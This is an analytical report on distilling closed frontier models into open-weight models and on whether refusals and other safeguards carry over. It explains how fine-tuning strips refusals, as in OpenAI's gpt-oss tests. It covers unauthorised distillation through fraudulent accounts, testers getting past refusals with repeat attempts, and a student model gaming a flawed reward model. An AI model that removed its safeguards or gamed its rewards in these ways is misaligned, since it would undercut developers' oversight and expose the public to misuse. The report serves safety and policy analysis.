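# Distillation from frontier model outputs and the spread of capable open-weight models without safeguards

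## What distillation is and why it matters for open-weight safeguards

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. In the simplest case for language models, a developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, stores the answers, and trains the student to give similar answers to the same questions. The developer needs only the teacher's text, not access to its internal workings.

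Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method" and gives the example of AI companies that distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. A company can also license others to train on its model's outputs. Distillation is authorised in both cases because the teacher model's owner has agreed to it.

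The strongest models are closed, meaning their developers keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. Every customer therefore receives answers that could be used for distillation. Many models also write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. This trace is valuable for distillation because a student model can learn the steps as well as the result. Anthropic reports prompts that asked its Claude models to spell out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms or its rules on who may have access. Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, has accused three Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation through fraudulent accounts. Some companies call the practice an attack or theft, but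 "unauthorised distillation" is a more neutral term for the same conduct.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter because its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, are public. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable ones are Chinese, and names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

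Developers can protect models against misuse by training them to refuse harmful requests, removing dangerous material from the training data, or running filters that check requests and answers. The provider of a closed model can also monitor its customers, ban some of them, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control permanently, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A filter shipped with an open-weight model is trivial to switch off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Refusal training changes the model itself, but a user can undo it by fine-tuning, a short round of further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*,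 Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this to the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general capabilities.

Tamper resistance is the property of an open-weight model whose safeguards are hard to remove even for someone who can retrain it. It is measured by the effort removal takes, because enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues therefore say that a defence can at best make the work sufficiently onerous. Current defences do not make it very onerous. Their inventors often report that they withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but when other researchers attack them, the best hold for several hundred training steps. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Removing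 dangerous subjects from the training data works better, at least for whole fields such as hazardous biology, though the model can still answer questions about a removed subject when a user supplies a textbook or paper. Even if a defence withstands thousands of steps, an attacker may need only minutes of computing and tens of dollars to overcome it. A developer that wants a serious barrier would have to invest much more in research than developers do now, or accept a greater loss of performance.

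### What tamper resistance can buy

Whether that spending is worthwhile depends on what a misuser would do otherwise. Suppose someone wants an AI model for a harmful purpose, and a protected open-weight model would serve. They can strip its safeguards, which takes some skill, data and computing, or get a different model whose developer never protected it. A calculating misuser weighs how useful each model would be against the effort and resources it requires, then picks the better option. Making safeguards harder to strip therefore hinders the misuser only up to the point where the unprotected model becomes the better option.

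Suppose the protected model is worth *P* to a misuser once its safeguards are stripped, and stripping them costs *R*. The best unprotected model is worth *U* and costs *C* to obtain. The misuser gets the larger of *P* − *R* and *U* − *C*. Without tamper resistance, *R* is close to zero and the misuser gets about *P*. With it, the misuser can still get *U* − *C*, however large *R* becomes. Tamper resistance can therefore reduce the misuser's gain by at most *P* − (*U* − *C*). If the unprotected model is a free download, this limit is *P* − *U*, the difference in useful capability between the two models. If the unprotected model is as good or better, the limit is zero.

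Suppose, for illustration, that the protected model is worth $100,000 to a misuser once its safeguards are removed. In one case, a comparable unprotected model, also worth $100,000, is free to download. In the other, the best free unprotected model is clearly weaker and worth $30,000.

| Cost of stripping the protected model | Misuser's net gain if a comparable free model exists | Misuser's net gain if only a weaker free model exists |
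|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $40,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| $90,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 |

If a comparable model without safeguards is available, the misuser downloads it, and the developer's spending on safeguards has no effect on this person. If only the weaker model is available, a stripping cost of $40,000 is a real loss, but the misuser still pays it. At $90,000, stripping would leave a gain of only $10,000, less than the $30,000 the weaker model is worth to the misuser, who therefore uses the weaker model. Raising the stripping cost above $70,000, the difference in value between the two models, adds no further protection.

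Distillation matters here because it could transfer capabilities from a closed model with safeguards to an open-weight model without them. A closed model that is stronger than any open release can serve as the teacher, and the student's developer may publish the student's weights without putting any effort into safeguards. The closed model's safeguards then become less useful, even though its developer has no say in any of this.

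OpenAI has used a version of this reasoning. Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to what they call differential harm, the change in malicious capability relative to what people could already get. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and compared it with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the larger gpt-oss model. The results contributed to the decision to release. The comparison probably overstated the added risk from gpt-oss, since the team did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way and so understated what they could do. OpenAI was deciding whether to publish at all, rather than how much to spend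 on tamper resistance, but both decisions depend on the best available alternative.

The argument applies only to people who set out to misuse a model and compare the alternatives, and most users do neither. An article in Tech Policy Press on government risk reviews argues that ordinary use of open-weight models carries foreseeable risks of its own, and that their developers should have to reduce them. Default refusals can help in ordinary use even if an expert could remove them in an afternoon. The argument also treats the other available models as fixed. If every developer of open-weight models reasoned this way, none would protect anything, even though each would be right about its own release. The argument therefore doesn't count against a rule that bound all the leading developers at once.

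Two models are "comparable" in the relevant sense if they serve a particular misuse equally well, and overall quality is a rough guide to that. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, proposes measuring this by multiplying a model's accuracy on dangerous questions by the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests. In tests on Meta's Llama 3 models, this product grew with model size once the researchers had removed the refusals. For some misuses, a model well behind the best is good enough. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Someone with that aim gains little from a stronger model, but a small deficit might matter a great deal for an attack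 that only the very best models can carry out.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The most recent general estimate puts open-weight models about three months behind publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Earlier lags were similar by the same method, at 71 days for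 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its release in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. Open-weight models are probably further behind the laboratories' best work, because the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general capability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, ranks GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, first among open-weight models, at a level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. For general capability, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months since January 2026. In July, the British institute AISI estimated the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025. The four-month estimate came from 70 short tasks,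 and the seven-month estimate came from simulated attacks on whole networks, where AISI had fewer tests and trusts the comparison less. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

These figures may somewhat overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to the public tests.

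In the cost comparison, the lag between open and closed models sets a rough upper limit on the benefit of tamper resistance. If a company published a tamper-resistant model as good as the best closed one, the protection would lose most of its value as unprotected models caught up, which would take some three to seven months depending on the misuse. Few open releases are that capable. Ergo scores below Kimi K3.1 Pro, so tamper resistance in Ergo would add no protection if misusers cared only about general scores and Kimi's safeguards were easy to strip. Both conditions need checking for each kind of misuse.

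### Three claims the argument needs

The cost comparison is a logical point that would hold wherever the unprotected models came from. Blaming distillation for weakening the case for tamper resistance requires three further empirical claims.

One claim is that a model's outputs can transfer its capabilities to another model. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a student model on a teacher model's answers, then compare it with the same model before the training or with a copy trained on other data. It matters which abilities improve, because a student that picks up only its teacher's tone or skill at school mathematics would not replace a protected model for someone who wants to break into a network.

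Distillation also matters because safeguards do not transfer along with the capability. Anthropic holds that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". This is true of filters and account bans, which stay on the provider's servers. It is less clear for refusals, because a student model could learn to imitate them from the teacher's outputs unless the distiller deletes them from the training data. The relevant evidence comes from safety tests, both on students with a known teacher and on released open-weight models. In AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused occasionally, and a few repeat attempts got around the refusals. Such a result shows that a misuser could get the model's help, but not whether the safeguards were lost in distillation or the developer never built strong ones.

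The last claim, that distillation accounts for much of what unprotected open-weight models can do, is the hardest to establish. Outsiders rarely know what a model trained on, so the evidence consists of companies' logs, official accusations, and indirect estimates from the pace of open-weight progress. Anthropic says that the advances of the laboratories it accuses depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but its evidence is counts of exchanges, which measure how much text the laboratories collected, not how much their models gained from it. Moonshot, one of the three accused laboratories, has credited the jump in Kimi K3's performance to original work on the model's architecture and denied that it came from distilling existing models, according to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary on the release of K3.1 Pro.

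This disagreement matters for policy. If distillation explains most of the progress, providers could widen the capability gap between protected and unprotected models by making their outputs harder to learn from, and tamper resistance would be more useful. If it explains little, comparable unprotected models will keep appearing however well providers protect their outputs from distillation.

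## Training experiments: how much capability a student gains

In 2023, the first student models trained on ChatGPT's outputs copied its style but gained little in accuracy. Students from 2025 made large gains in mathematics and programming, in one case from only 1,000 examples. How much a student gains depends heavily on what its developer collects from the teacher and how the developer uses it.

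### What a developer can take from a teacher

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the original form of distillation, the student model learns to reproduce all of the teacher model's probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed this method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) to shrink large networks that recognised images and speech. A network shown a picture of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the probability it gives "carrot". These relative probabilities show how the teacher generalises, and a student that sees only the label "BMW" learns nothing about them.

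The conversion from scores to probabilities is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so that small ones become large enough to learn from. If *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, training minimises

*L* = *w* · *T*² · (−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ) + (1 − *w*) · (−log *q*(correct answer))

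The first bracket is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second is the ordinary training loss on the correct answer, when that is known, computed at a temperature of 1. The weight *w* sets the balance between the two, and Hinton and his colleagues generally got the best results with most of the weight on the teacher's probabilities. The factor *T*² keeps that balance steady when the temperature changes.

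Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the sentence so far is "The cat slept on the". At a temperature of 1, the teacher gives "sofa" a probability of 0.70, "mat" 0.25 and "moon" 0.05. The student gives them 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. Training on the full probabilities moves each of the student's scores in proportion to the difference between the teacher's probability and the student's, so "sofa" rises by 0.20 units, "mat" rises by 0.05 and "moon" falls by 0.25. Training only on the word the teacher wrote, "sofa", treats that word as certain. "Sofa" then rises by 0.50 and "moon" falls by 0.30, but "mat" also falls, by 0.20, even though it is a good answer. The student learns the right proportions only from many samples, including some in which the teacher writes "mat".

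A teacher's full probabilities can give a student a lot of information. In a test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when trained on the probabilities of a large teacher, which made 67 itself. The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. After they adjusted a single parameter, the student still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits held information about what a 3 looks like.

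This method requires the teacher's probability for every token at every step. The owner of a model has these, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher, but commercial APIs usually hide them, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) point out in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Someone distilling another company's closed model generally has to work from the text alone. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, describe fine-tuning on that text as a common and effective substitute. For a question *x* and a teacher's answer of *n* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the student minimises

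*L* = −(1/*n*) Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Training makes the student more likely to produce each token of the teacher's answer, given the question and the tokens before it. An ordinary customer account is enough for this. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) write a distiller's objective as the average training loss over all the answers collected. Under standard assumptions, their upper bound on the gap between the student's error on those answers and its error on new ones shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so quadrupling the answers halves the bound. They also observe that copying a model's general behaviour takes queries across many subjects, whereas distillers who want one valuable capability, such as coding, can use all their queries on it.

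A teacher can also serve as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to a question, something scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model R1. It draws 16 answers per question and gives each one an advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of all *r*) / (standard deviation of all *r*)

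where *r*ᵢ is the answer's score. If 4 of the 16 are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training raises or lowers their probability accordingly. A simple program can check a mathematical answer, so mathematics needs no teacher. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 compare pairs of answers, four times per pair. It kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and trained a separate scoring model on them.

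Another developer could use a rival's closed model as the grader instead of V3, with ordinary API access. It would not need the model's reasoning traces, because a grader only has to return a verdict. But DeepSeek found that the student's reward could keep rising while its performance on programming problems fell, because the student was exploiting flaws in the scoring model. The company therefore used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

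Finally, the teacher can write training tasks. Gudibande and colleagues started from ten factual questions with answers, showed ChatGPT five at a time, and had it produce 6,000 similar ones. DeepSeek collected 7,655 competitive programming problems whose test cases were not public and had its V2.5 model write programs to generate new test cases. DeepSeek then used known correct and incorrect solutions to discard bad tests. This approach again requires only text access to the teacher. The student may never see a solution by the teacher, because good tests let it learn from its own attempts.

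Most published experiments measure only fine-tuning on text, so their scores don't include any gains a developer could get from using a stronger model as a grader or task writer. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that their own study had this limitation.

### ChatGPT's first imitators

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on the outputs of OpenAI's systems. Alpaca, by Taori and colleagues at Stanford, was one of the best-known resulting models. Vicuna's developers claimed that their similar model had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

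Gudibande and colleagues tested this by training their own imitators. The base models they started from were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. They trained these on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Most of the data came from conversations that users had posted online, so the team collected it for free and without using OpenAI's API. The training ran on a single server with eight graphics processors (GPUs) or on rented Google chips.

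Crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. But on standard tests of factual knowledge, coding and general academic knowledge, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data did not help. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ChatGPT scored 31, and the students scored as follows:

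| Base model | Before training | After broad ChatGPT conversations | After 6,000 ChatGPT-written factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The crowd workers had been rating style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without training on ChatGPT's outputs also used a list 13% of the time. The most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT on a second try. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The students also picked up some of ChatGPT's tendency to avoid toxic text. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning methods, the best student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its answer was entirely wrong.

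Gudibande and colleagues attributed this to the small amount of imitation data, perhaps a thousandth of the text used in pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training. In their view, a model gains its knowledge in pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use that knowledge. Using a larger base model raised scores far more than adding imitation data did. But narrow training on 6,000 questions of the right kind let LLaMA 13B close 7 of the 11 points between itself and ChatGPT. Some of that gain may come from practice in giving short factual answers rather than from learning new facts, since the test does not separate the two.

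### R1 and its students

DeepSeek published far better results in January 2025. It had trained R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, which led the model to write long reasoning traces in which it checked and revised its own work. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, on 804,745 examples, without using reinforcement learning on these students. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, with traces from an intermediate version of R1. DeepSeek sampled several answers per problem and kept only correct ones. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each and totaled about 4.3 billion, nearly 30 times the size of the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues used.

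The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. GPT-4o was an OpenAI model that did not produce long reasoning traces.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
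| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

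The smallest student, which could run on a laptop, solved three times as many competition problems as GPT-4o. It was still much worse than GPT-4o at science questions and programming, so the skill it had gained was narrow.

The comparison on the 32-billion-parameter model is the most informative part of the study because it tests distillation against reinforcement learning without a teacher. DeepSeek trained one copy of the Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, and another copy on the 800,000 examples. The distilled copy scored higher on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME. In effect, it benefited from the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had already run on a 671-billion-parameter model. Some small models could not have developed such reasoning through their own reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek tried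 it on two earlier models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, their answers grew longer and more repetitive and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve.

Distillation was also cheap for DeepSeek. Creating the examples took about 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 at the company's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The reinforcement learning and other training behind R1 and its predecessor R1-Zero cost about $284,000 at the same price. These figures exclude the cost of R1's base model, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives no cost for training the students. Because DeepSeek owned the teacher, it could collect as many full traces as it wanted. Customers of closed models often can't, because some providers show only summaries. Anthropic has compared how much students learn from full traces and from summaries.

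### One thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used less than a hundredth as much data in *s1*. They gathered 59,029 questions, obtained a reasoning trace for each from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, and selected 1,000 that were well formatted, difficult and varied. They selected for difficulty by removing questions that either of two Qwen models could solve and favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs. That is about 7 GPU hours, or $14 at DeepSeek's assumed rate.

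The student model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% for its teacher, Gemini. Its score on a broader set of 500 competition problems rose from 84.0% to 92.6%, and its GPQA Diamond score rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. Appending the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped reasoning raised its AIME score further, to 56.7%, but that gain came from a technique applied at the time of use, not from the teacher.

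Training on all 59,000 examples gave about the same result as training on the selected thousand, but took 394 GPU hours instead of 7. A random thousand did clearly worse, scoring 36.7% on AIME. These differences are rough, because a single AIME problem is worth more than three points. The team collected all 59,000 traces from the teacher before discarding most of them, so 59,000, rather than 1,000, is the relevant figure for a provider looking for distillers in its logs.

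### Form or content

An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions in the *s1* training set correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest on purpose because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. They suggest that Qwen's pretraining data already contained a great deal of reasoning and that fine-tuning merely activated its ability to reason.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained students on altered traces. Wrong solutions did little harm, and neither did deleting typical reasoning words. The students' gains depended on the structure of the trace, meaning the way a long solution includes reflection, backtracking and checking. According to Ngo and Chattopadhyay, Lippmann and Yang (2025) wrote synthetic examples with a consistent, systematic layout, and students learned more from these than from an original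 dataset of complex reasoning by a stronger model. Lippmann and Yang concluded that much of the gain from distillation comes from copying style.

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) finds that a student distilled from R1 closely resembles its teacher in word use, particularly in human-sounding expressions and logical connectives. This is weaker evidence, because it confirms that the student imitated R1's way of writing but not that the imitation made it better at mathematics.

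In 2023, student models that sounded right but were wrong were dismissed as having copied ChatGPT's style. They had learned how its finished answers looked, and tidy formatting does not make an answer more likely to be true. A reasoning trace shows how a model works through a problem. A student that learns from traces to test a result and start again when it fails will get more results right.

If a student learns mainly from the form of the traces rather than their content, a distiller needs relatively few of them, and a provider that hides them after a competitor has collected some has acted too late. The teacher would also be passing on less knowledge than the student's scores suggest. A base model that already knows a great deal about software might become much better at finding flaws in it. A model whose developer removed hazardous biology from its training data would have less knowledge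 of that subject to apply its new habits to, unless the distiller also collected answers about biology.

### Why the results changed between 2023 and 2025

Better base models probably explain much of the difference. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already solved 84% of the 500 competition problems before the *s1* team trained it, so it had plenty of ability for training to bring out. LLaMA 13B had far less. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' finding that a better base model helped more than additional imitation data.

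The teachers' outputs had changed too. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 seldom contained the failed attempts and corrections that are common in modern reasoning traces, and the users who posted them had not selected them for difficulty or correctness. Later teams did select their examples, although *s1* included wrong solutions, which suggests that correctness was not essential. A large dataset was not essential either, given the results from 1,000 examples.

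R1's students and *s1* also had narrower targets, since they trained mainly on problems with definite answers and researchers tested them on similar problems. Gudibande and colleagues failed to copy ChatGPT in general but largely succeeded in copying its answers to one kind of question. The gains of R1's students and *s1* are smaller on less similar problems. The 32-billion-parameter student of R1 scores 46 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on AIME but only 13 points higher on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on scientific knowledge. This comparison is approximate because DeepSeek started from the base version of the model, not the Instruct version.

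No study has changed these factors one at a time across the two periods, so how much each one matters remains uncertain. But the later work doesn't refute the earlier work, because nobody has shown that training a student on a modest set of outputs can reproduce all of a strong model's knowledge.

### Distilling agents

Many serious misuses, such as breaking into a network, require an agent, which is a model that uses tools over many steps. The training data for a student agent consists of trajectories, which *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) defines as repeated cycles of thought, action and observation. An agent might decide to search for a file, run the search, read the result and decide what to do next. A student fine-tuned on trajectories learns to choose actions as well as write text.

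Small sets of trajectories can also help here. In *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 127 trajectories raised its success rate on 400 test tasks from 15.25% to 34%. The same number of better trajectories, from a teacher given extra information about what its tools return, raised the rate to 42%.

*AgentTune* (2026) trained much smaller students, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the trajectories of a 9-billion-parameter agent that answers legal questions. The most successful version excluded text retrieved by the tools from the training loss, so the student learned the teacher's decisions without learning to reproduce documents. On a benchmark of legal contracts, the smaller student scored 45.8%, 4.8 points higher than when the loss included that text. As with reasoning traces, students seem to benefit mainly from learning the teacher's procedure.

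In one published case, SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open model for repairing software, was trained on trajectories from Anthropic's closed model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares 284 runs of the teacher with 498 runs of the student on real software problems. The student used all the types of action the teacher used but varied them less. Its successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use, and its failed runs shared 19.3%. The paper suggests that closer mimicry could improve success, but a difference of 1.1 percentage points is weak evidence for that.

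*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes a known limit of recorded trajectories. Once a student makes a mistake that its teacher would not have made, it is in a situation that the recordings may not cover. More recordings don't necessarily help, and the student needs guidance on its own runs. In *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), the student proposes each step and the teacher accepts or corrects it, while the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Most commercial APIs do not return enough information to match those probabilities. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) first fine-tunes the student on teacher trajectories that ended in correct answers, then also has the student explore and the teacher correct it.

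*Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* warns that agent training may weaken a small model at the ordinary step-by-step reasoning it was already good at. All these students are small by current standards, and none of the tasks resembles a long attack on a defended network. The experiments show that tool use transfers, but they give little idea of how well the most difficult agent work would transfer.

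### How the benefit changes with scale

The students so far began as finished models. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied distillation during pretraining itself, using the teacher's full probabilities. At Apple, they trained many pairs of teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1%. Loss measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. In simplified form,

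*L*(student) = *L*(teacher) + *g* · (*A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ)ᵞ

where *N* is the number of parameters in the student, *D* is the number of tokens it learns from, and *A*, *B*, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The factor *g* depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss that the student would have reached by ordinary training. It grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

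A stronger teacher therefore lowers the first term but raises the second, and beyond some point the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The teacher's size has no separate effect, so two teachers with the same loss produce equally good students. In some runs the student did better than its teacher.

The formula also indicates when distillation is worthwhile. With limited computing or data, a student trained with a teacher beats the same model trained without one. With enough computing or data, ordinary training does at least as well, though the amount needed is higher for larger students. A developer that would have to train a teacher just to produce a single student would do better to train the student directly. A developer distilling a commercial model avoids this problem because someone else has already paid to train the teacher.

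These results apply only loosely to distillation through an API. The study used every token's probability, measured loss rather than skill at mathematics or hacking, and tested models only up to 12.6 billion parameters. The results still suggest that a teacher mainly saves a developer computing and data. A developer with enough of both would gain less from the same outputs, and might gain nothing.

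### What controlled students cannot settle

In a controlled experiment, the teacher's outputs are the only addition, so researchers can attribute the whole improvement to them. A frontier-scale developer also does its own pretraining and reinforcement learning and writes its own data. Measuring what distillation contributed would require comparing the developer's model with the one it would have built without the outputs, and nobody outside the company can make that comparison. Scores before and after fine-tuning are not a substitute, because the developer might have reached the same level by other means, at a higher cost or a few months later.

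DeepSeek's own work shows that the gain from distillation can vary greatly with the size of the student. Reinforcement learning alone took Qwen 32B to 47.0% on AIME 2024, well below the score of the same model distilled from R1. The same approach on DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter base model produced R1-Zero, whose score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, with no prior fine-tuning on reasoning traces. A teacher as good as R1 could have added at most about two points to that score, although it might have saved much of the $202,000 that DeepSeek says R1-Zero's training cost.

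Even that comparison doesn't account for what the base model learned in pretraining. Pretraining data comes largely from the web, where people post chatbots' answers, so a base model may have learned from other companies' models before any experiment starts. To address this, DeepSeek repeated its reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen's developers had fine-tuned in the usual way. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve a model that had never seen a reasoning model's traces, but the test doesn't measure the effect of older chatbots' outputs in the pretraining data.

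The experiments may also understate what a large developer could gain. DeepSeek gave its students no reinforcement learning after distillation, though it expected that this would have improved them substantially. A company with its own training programme would be unlikely to stop at distillation. It could first train a model on the teacher's traces, then continue with reinforcement learning, using the teacher to grade answers and write tasks. It is less clear whether this combination can take a student past its teacher. All six of R1's students scored below R1 on every test in the table, and *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going further "may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning".

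## Safety tests: whether safeguards reach the student and released open models

Distillation does not reliably transfer a teacher's refusals to the student, and it can weaken refusals the student already had. A developer can repair much of this damage with little effort. The leading open-weight models now refuse most direct harmful requests, but testers easily get around those refusals, and developers have published very little evidence that their safeguards survive retraining.

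### How safeguards get lost

A student does not receive the provider's filters, but it could learn to refuse from examples in the teacher's text. However, a distiller who wants skill at mathematics or programming asks about those subjects, and the teacher seldom refuses such questions. Distillers also clean their data, which can remove refusals unintentionally. For example, DeepSeek kept only correct solutions when it prepared R1's reasoning examples, a rule that would exclude any refusal.

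Many students refuse harmful requests before distillation begins, because the distiller starts from a model whose maker trained it to do so. Further training can weaken those refusals even if all the new data is harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines what changes inside models when this happens, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the smaller of R1's two Llama students. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then fine-tuned the model 15 times on general instructions, school mathematics or medical questions.

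When applied at the end of the request, the probe worked as well after every round of fine-tuning as before. Where the model begins its reply, the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank to 60–70% of its original size after training on general instructions and to 80–89% after training on mathematics. Training on medical questions made almost no difference. So the network still encodes that a request is harmful, but more weakly where the reply starts. This model also almost stopped writing out its reasoning after instruction training, so a change in how often it complies does not cleanly measure refusal.

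### Refusals before and after reasoning distillation

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) makes the broadest comparison, testing six pairs of models, before and after distillation, on Chinese-language questions in 17 risk categories. It found that refusals and responsible replies both declined significantly after distillation, especially on questions involving discrimination.

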